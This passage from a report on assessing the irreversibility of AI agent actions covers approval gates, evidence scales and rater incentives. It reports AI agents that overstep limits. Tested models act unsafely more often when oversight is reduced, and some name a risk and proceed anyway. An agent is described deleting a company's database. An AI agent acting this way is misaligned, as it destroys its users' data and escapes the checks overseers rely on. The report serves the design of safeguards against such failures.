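| Staff cannot buy without the agent | 60% | $10,000 a month for 12 months, plus $600,000 to retrain | $432,000 |

These figures are also guesses, but a colleague can challenge the 24 months or the $500,000 separately, which is harder to do with a score of 4. The network would still need to show how uncertain the figures are.

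### How agents respond when actions become irreversible

If AI agents could reliably recognise irreversible actions and stop before taking them, an organisation would have less need for a gate. AURA-Eval, the test by Shang and colleagues, is relevant because it varies reversibility along with five other features of risk: harm intensity, the number of people or things affected, their vulnerability, how much else depends on them, and whether anyone can review the action first.

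A record rewritten to vary reversibility might replace a delete function that keeps a recoverable copy with one that does not. The user's request and the agent's earlier thoughts and actions stay the same. The tested model reads the record up to the point of decision and writes the next thought and action, which a panel of three language models judges safe or unsafe.

Shang and colleagues also set rules to keep the features apart. Whether backups exist counts as reversibility, not vulnerability, and permanently deleting worthless temporary files counts as highly irreversible even though it does no harm. Of the 916 usable rewrites of all kinds, 650 passed review. Human audits of early versions still found that some rewrites changed several features at once, so the researchers tightened the rules. An assessor filling in three columns on a form, without reviewers, will probably mix up the features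 more often.

The final test has 1,249 items, 112 of which vary reversibility. Shang and colleagues ran 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have since been replaced by newer models. When the models could not carry out the request safely, they acted unsafely most often in the versions with less oversight (60% on average) and in those affecting more people or things (57%). The rate in the versions that vary reversibility was therefore at most 57%.

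A rate like this doesn't show how agents respond to the change itself, because they may already have been acting unsafely in the original record. The 57% rate for scale can mislead, for example, because making an action affect more people or things turned only 14 of 78 safe responses unsafe, a much smaller share than removing oversight did. The researchers made this before-and-after comparison for scale and oversight. A similar one for reversibility would show whether agents become more careful when they cannot undo an action.

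Recognising a danger does not always stop an agent from going ahead. In about 22% of the unsafe responses to changes in scale or oversight, the agent had explicitly named the risk before acting. Tang, Li and colleagues report in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Safety Awareness-Execution Gaps of LM Agents* that agents often answer correctly that a command to delete everything on a computer is dangerous, but may run such a command during a task. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also called the deletion irreversible, but only afterwards. A gate should therefore not depend on the agent's judgement. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, works whether or not the agent understands what it is doing.

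### Evidence for a rating

An irreversibility rating is easier to check if each level refers to what a named party could do, at what cost and by when. The hospital network might use a scale like this one, which asks for more evidence the lower the rating, except at the very top:

| Irreversibility | What the network could do | Evidence the assessor needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Restore the earlier situation within a day, using its own staff | A complete and successful trial in the last three months |
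| 2 | Restore it within a month from existing budgets | A successful trial on a representative part |
| 3 | Restore it within a year and within an agreed limit on spending | A costed plan, a named person in charge and a trial of the hardest step |
| 4 | Restore it only by exceeding the limit, taking over a year or getting help it cannot count on | None, because this is the default |
| 5 | Nothing, at any price | An explanation of why every realistic route is closed |

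The spending limit matters because organisations differ in what they consider too expensive to undo. Zhai and colleagues, for example, classify an action as irreversible if the cost of compensating for it is "prohibitive". An assessor can apply that test only after deciding who would pay. The named person matters because a plan that depends on another department or a vendor may fail when that party has other priorities.

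Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration after a single action by an agent. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already be able to restore it without help, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the changed state. The purchasing agent's conversion of the stock records might meet the first two conditions if the network kept a copy of the old records and the right to reload it. It would fail the third as soon as a supplier shipped goods based on the new records.

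Trials are necessary because an action's name may not reveal how recovery can fail. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a simple box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. They also tested the documented command for undoing a saved change in Git, a system that tracks versions of files. The command normally worked, but when the agent had been in the middle of merging two versions, it restored the files without the record of the unfinished merge. These are small tests on cases chosen to be difficult, but they show why an undo command is weak evidence for a rating of 1. A good trial also checks that recovery preserves other people's later work.

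Ratings need to change as dependence grows. In the earlier calculation, the 24th integration pushed the cost of replacing the purchasing agent past the network's limit. On the scale above, that moves the rating for the agent's work as a whole from 3 to 4. If the agent adds 50 integrations a year, it reaches the 24th in just under six months, but with annual reviews the rating would not change until the cost was more than three times the limit. Reviewing the rating after every ten integrations would be better than reviewing it on a fixed date.

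The network could also put its gate there, by requiring someone to approve any integration that takes the total cost of replacement above the limit. That rule would stop the 24th integration. A gate that assessed each action separately would let every integration through, because no single request would be a request to become dependent on the agent. *POLAR* could support a similar rule, since it produces both a yes-or-no gate and a running total of losses.

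### Disagreement and incentives

Even with a defined scale, two people may rate the same action differently. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools that AI agents can use, for which the project already had draft ratings on the R0 to R4 scale. He rated 148 of them, and 75 of his ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. He is one of the two authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had suggested, so this was not an independent check. The reasons for the differences included whether to count outsiders seeing the change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for the tool failing. An organisation could settle the first two by specifying them in its definition of reversibility, and the third with a rule about what the rating covers.

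Raters also disagree because they lack information. *AI Harmonics* reports that this often leads curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to give the same incident different severities. Finer scales may also make agreement harder. In AURA-Eval's checks with human raters, all three raters agreed on whether an action was safe in 70 of 84 cases, but in only 41 of 82 when they rated an agent's awareness of risk on a four-level scale.

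Averaging the raters' scores would hide their disagreement, which is useful information. The five language models in a larger AURA-Eval panel matched the human verdict on whether an action was safe in 37 of 38 cases when they all agreed, but in 29 of 46 when only a majority did. If one of the hospital's raters gives the supplier dependence a 2 and another gives it a 5, the managers should find out why before they enter 3.5. One rater may know about a second supplier that the other doesn't.

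Raters can also have reasons to understate irreversibility. Under the gate, a project manager who lowers the supplier case's irreversibility from 4 to 3 no longer needs approval, while under averaging the same change only lowers the score from 10.5 to 9. A gate therefore gives raters a stronger incentive to understate, mainly for harms near the threshold.

The temptation is greater when someone else would bear the loss. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for the indirect damage their agents cause, which leaves users with uncompensated losses. *AI Harmonics* similarly criticizes most AI risk assessments for taking the provider's point of view and overlooking the people harmed.

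It is less clear how often people understate irreversibility. Many tools for AI agents come with hints from their makers about whether they only read data or can destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes for 481 tools. The result was stricter than their draft rating for 85 tools and more lenient for 33, so the hints showed no general pattern of understatement. But the conversion treats any tool that can change something and deals with outside systems as irreversible, which makes the hints look stricter than their makers may have intended. For 20 tools, the hints would have let an agent act without an approval that the draft ratings required.

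Raters may also overstate, especially if they expect blame for a permanent loss but not for a delay. If they rate everything 4 or 5, the gate will produce so many requests that managers may stop reading them.

Making 4 the default removes the easiest way to understate irreversibility, which is to claim, without testing, that recovery is possible. The network could also have someone outside the project do the rating. Insurance might help, because an insurer that underestimated irreversibility would lose money. Xu and colleagues propose pricing cover from records of what an agent did and what the customer stood to lose. Experts accepted 295 of their 300 loss labels unchanged. But insurers do not yet have a history of claims about AI agents, so much of the evidence for the proposal comes from simulated customers.

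An easier check is to have the people who rate a harm predict the result of the next trial. Suppose the purchasing department predicts that its staff could manage for a week without the agent, but in the trial the shelves start to empty on the second day. The assessor should then raise the department's rating of that harm and review its other ratings.
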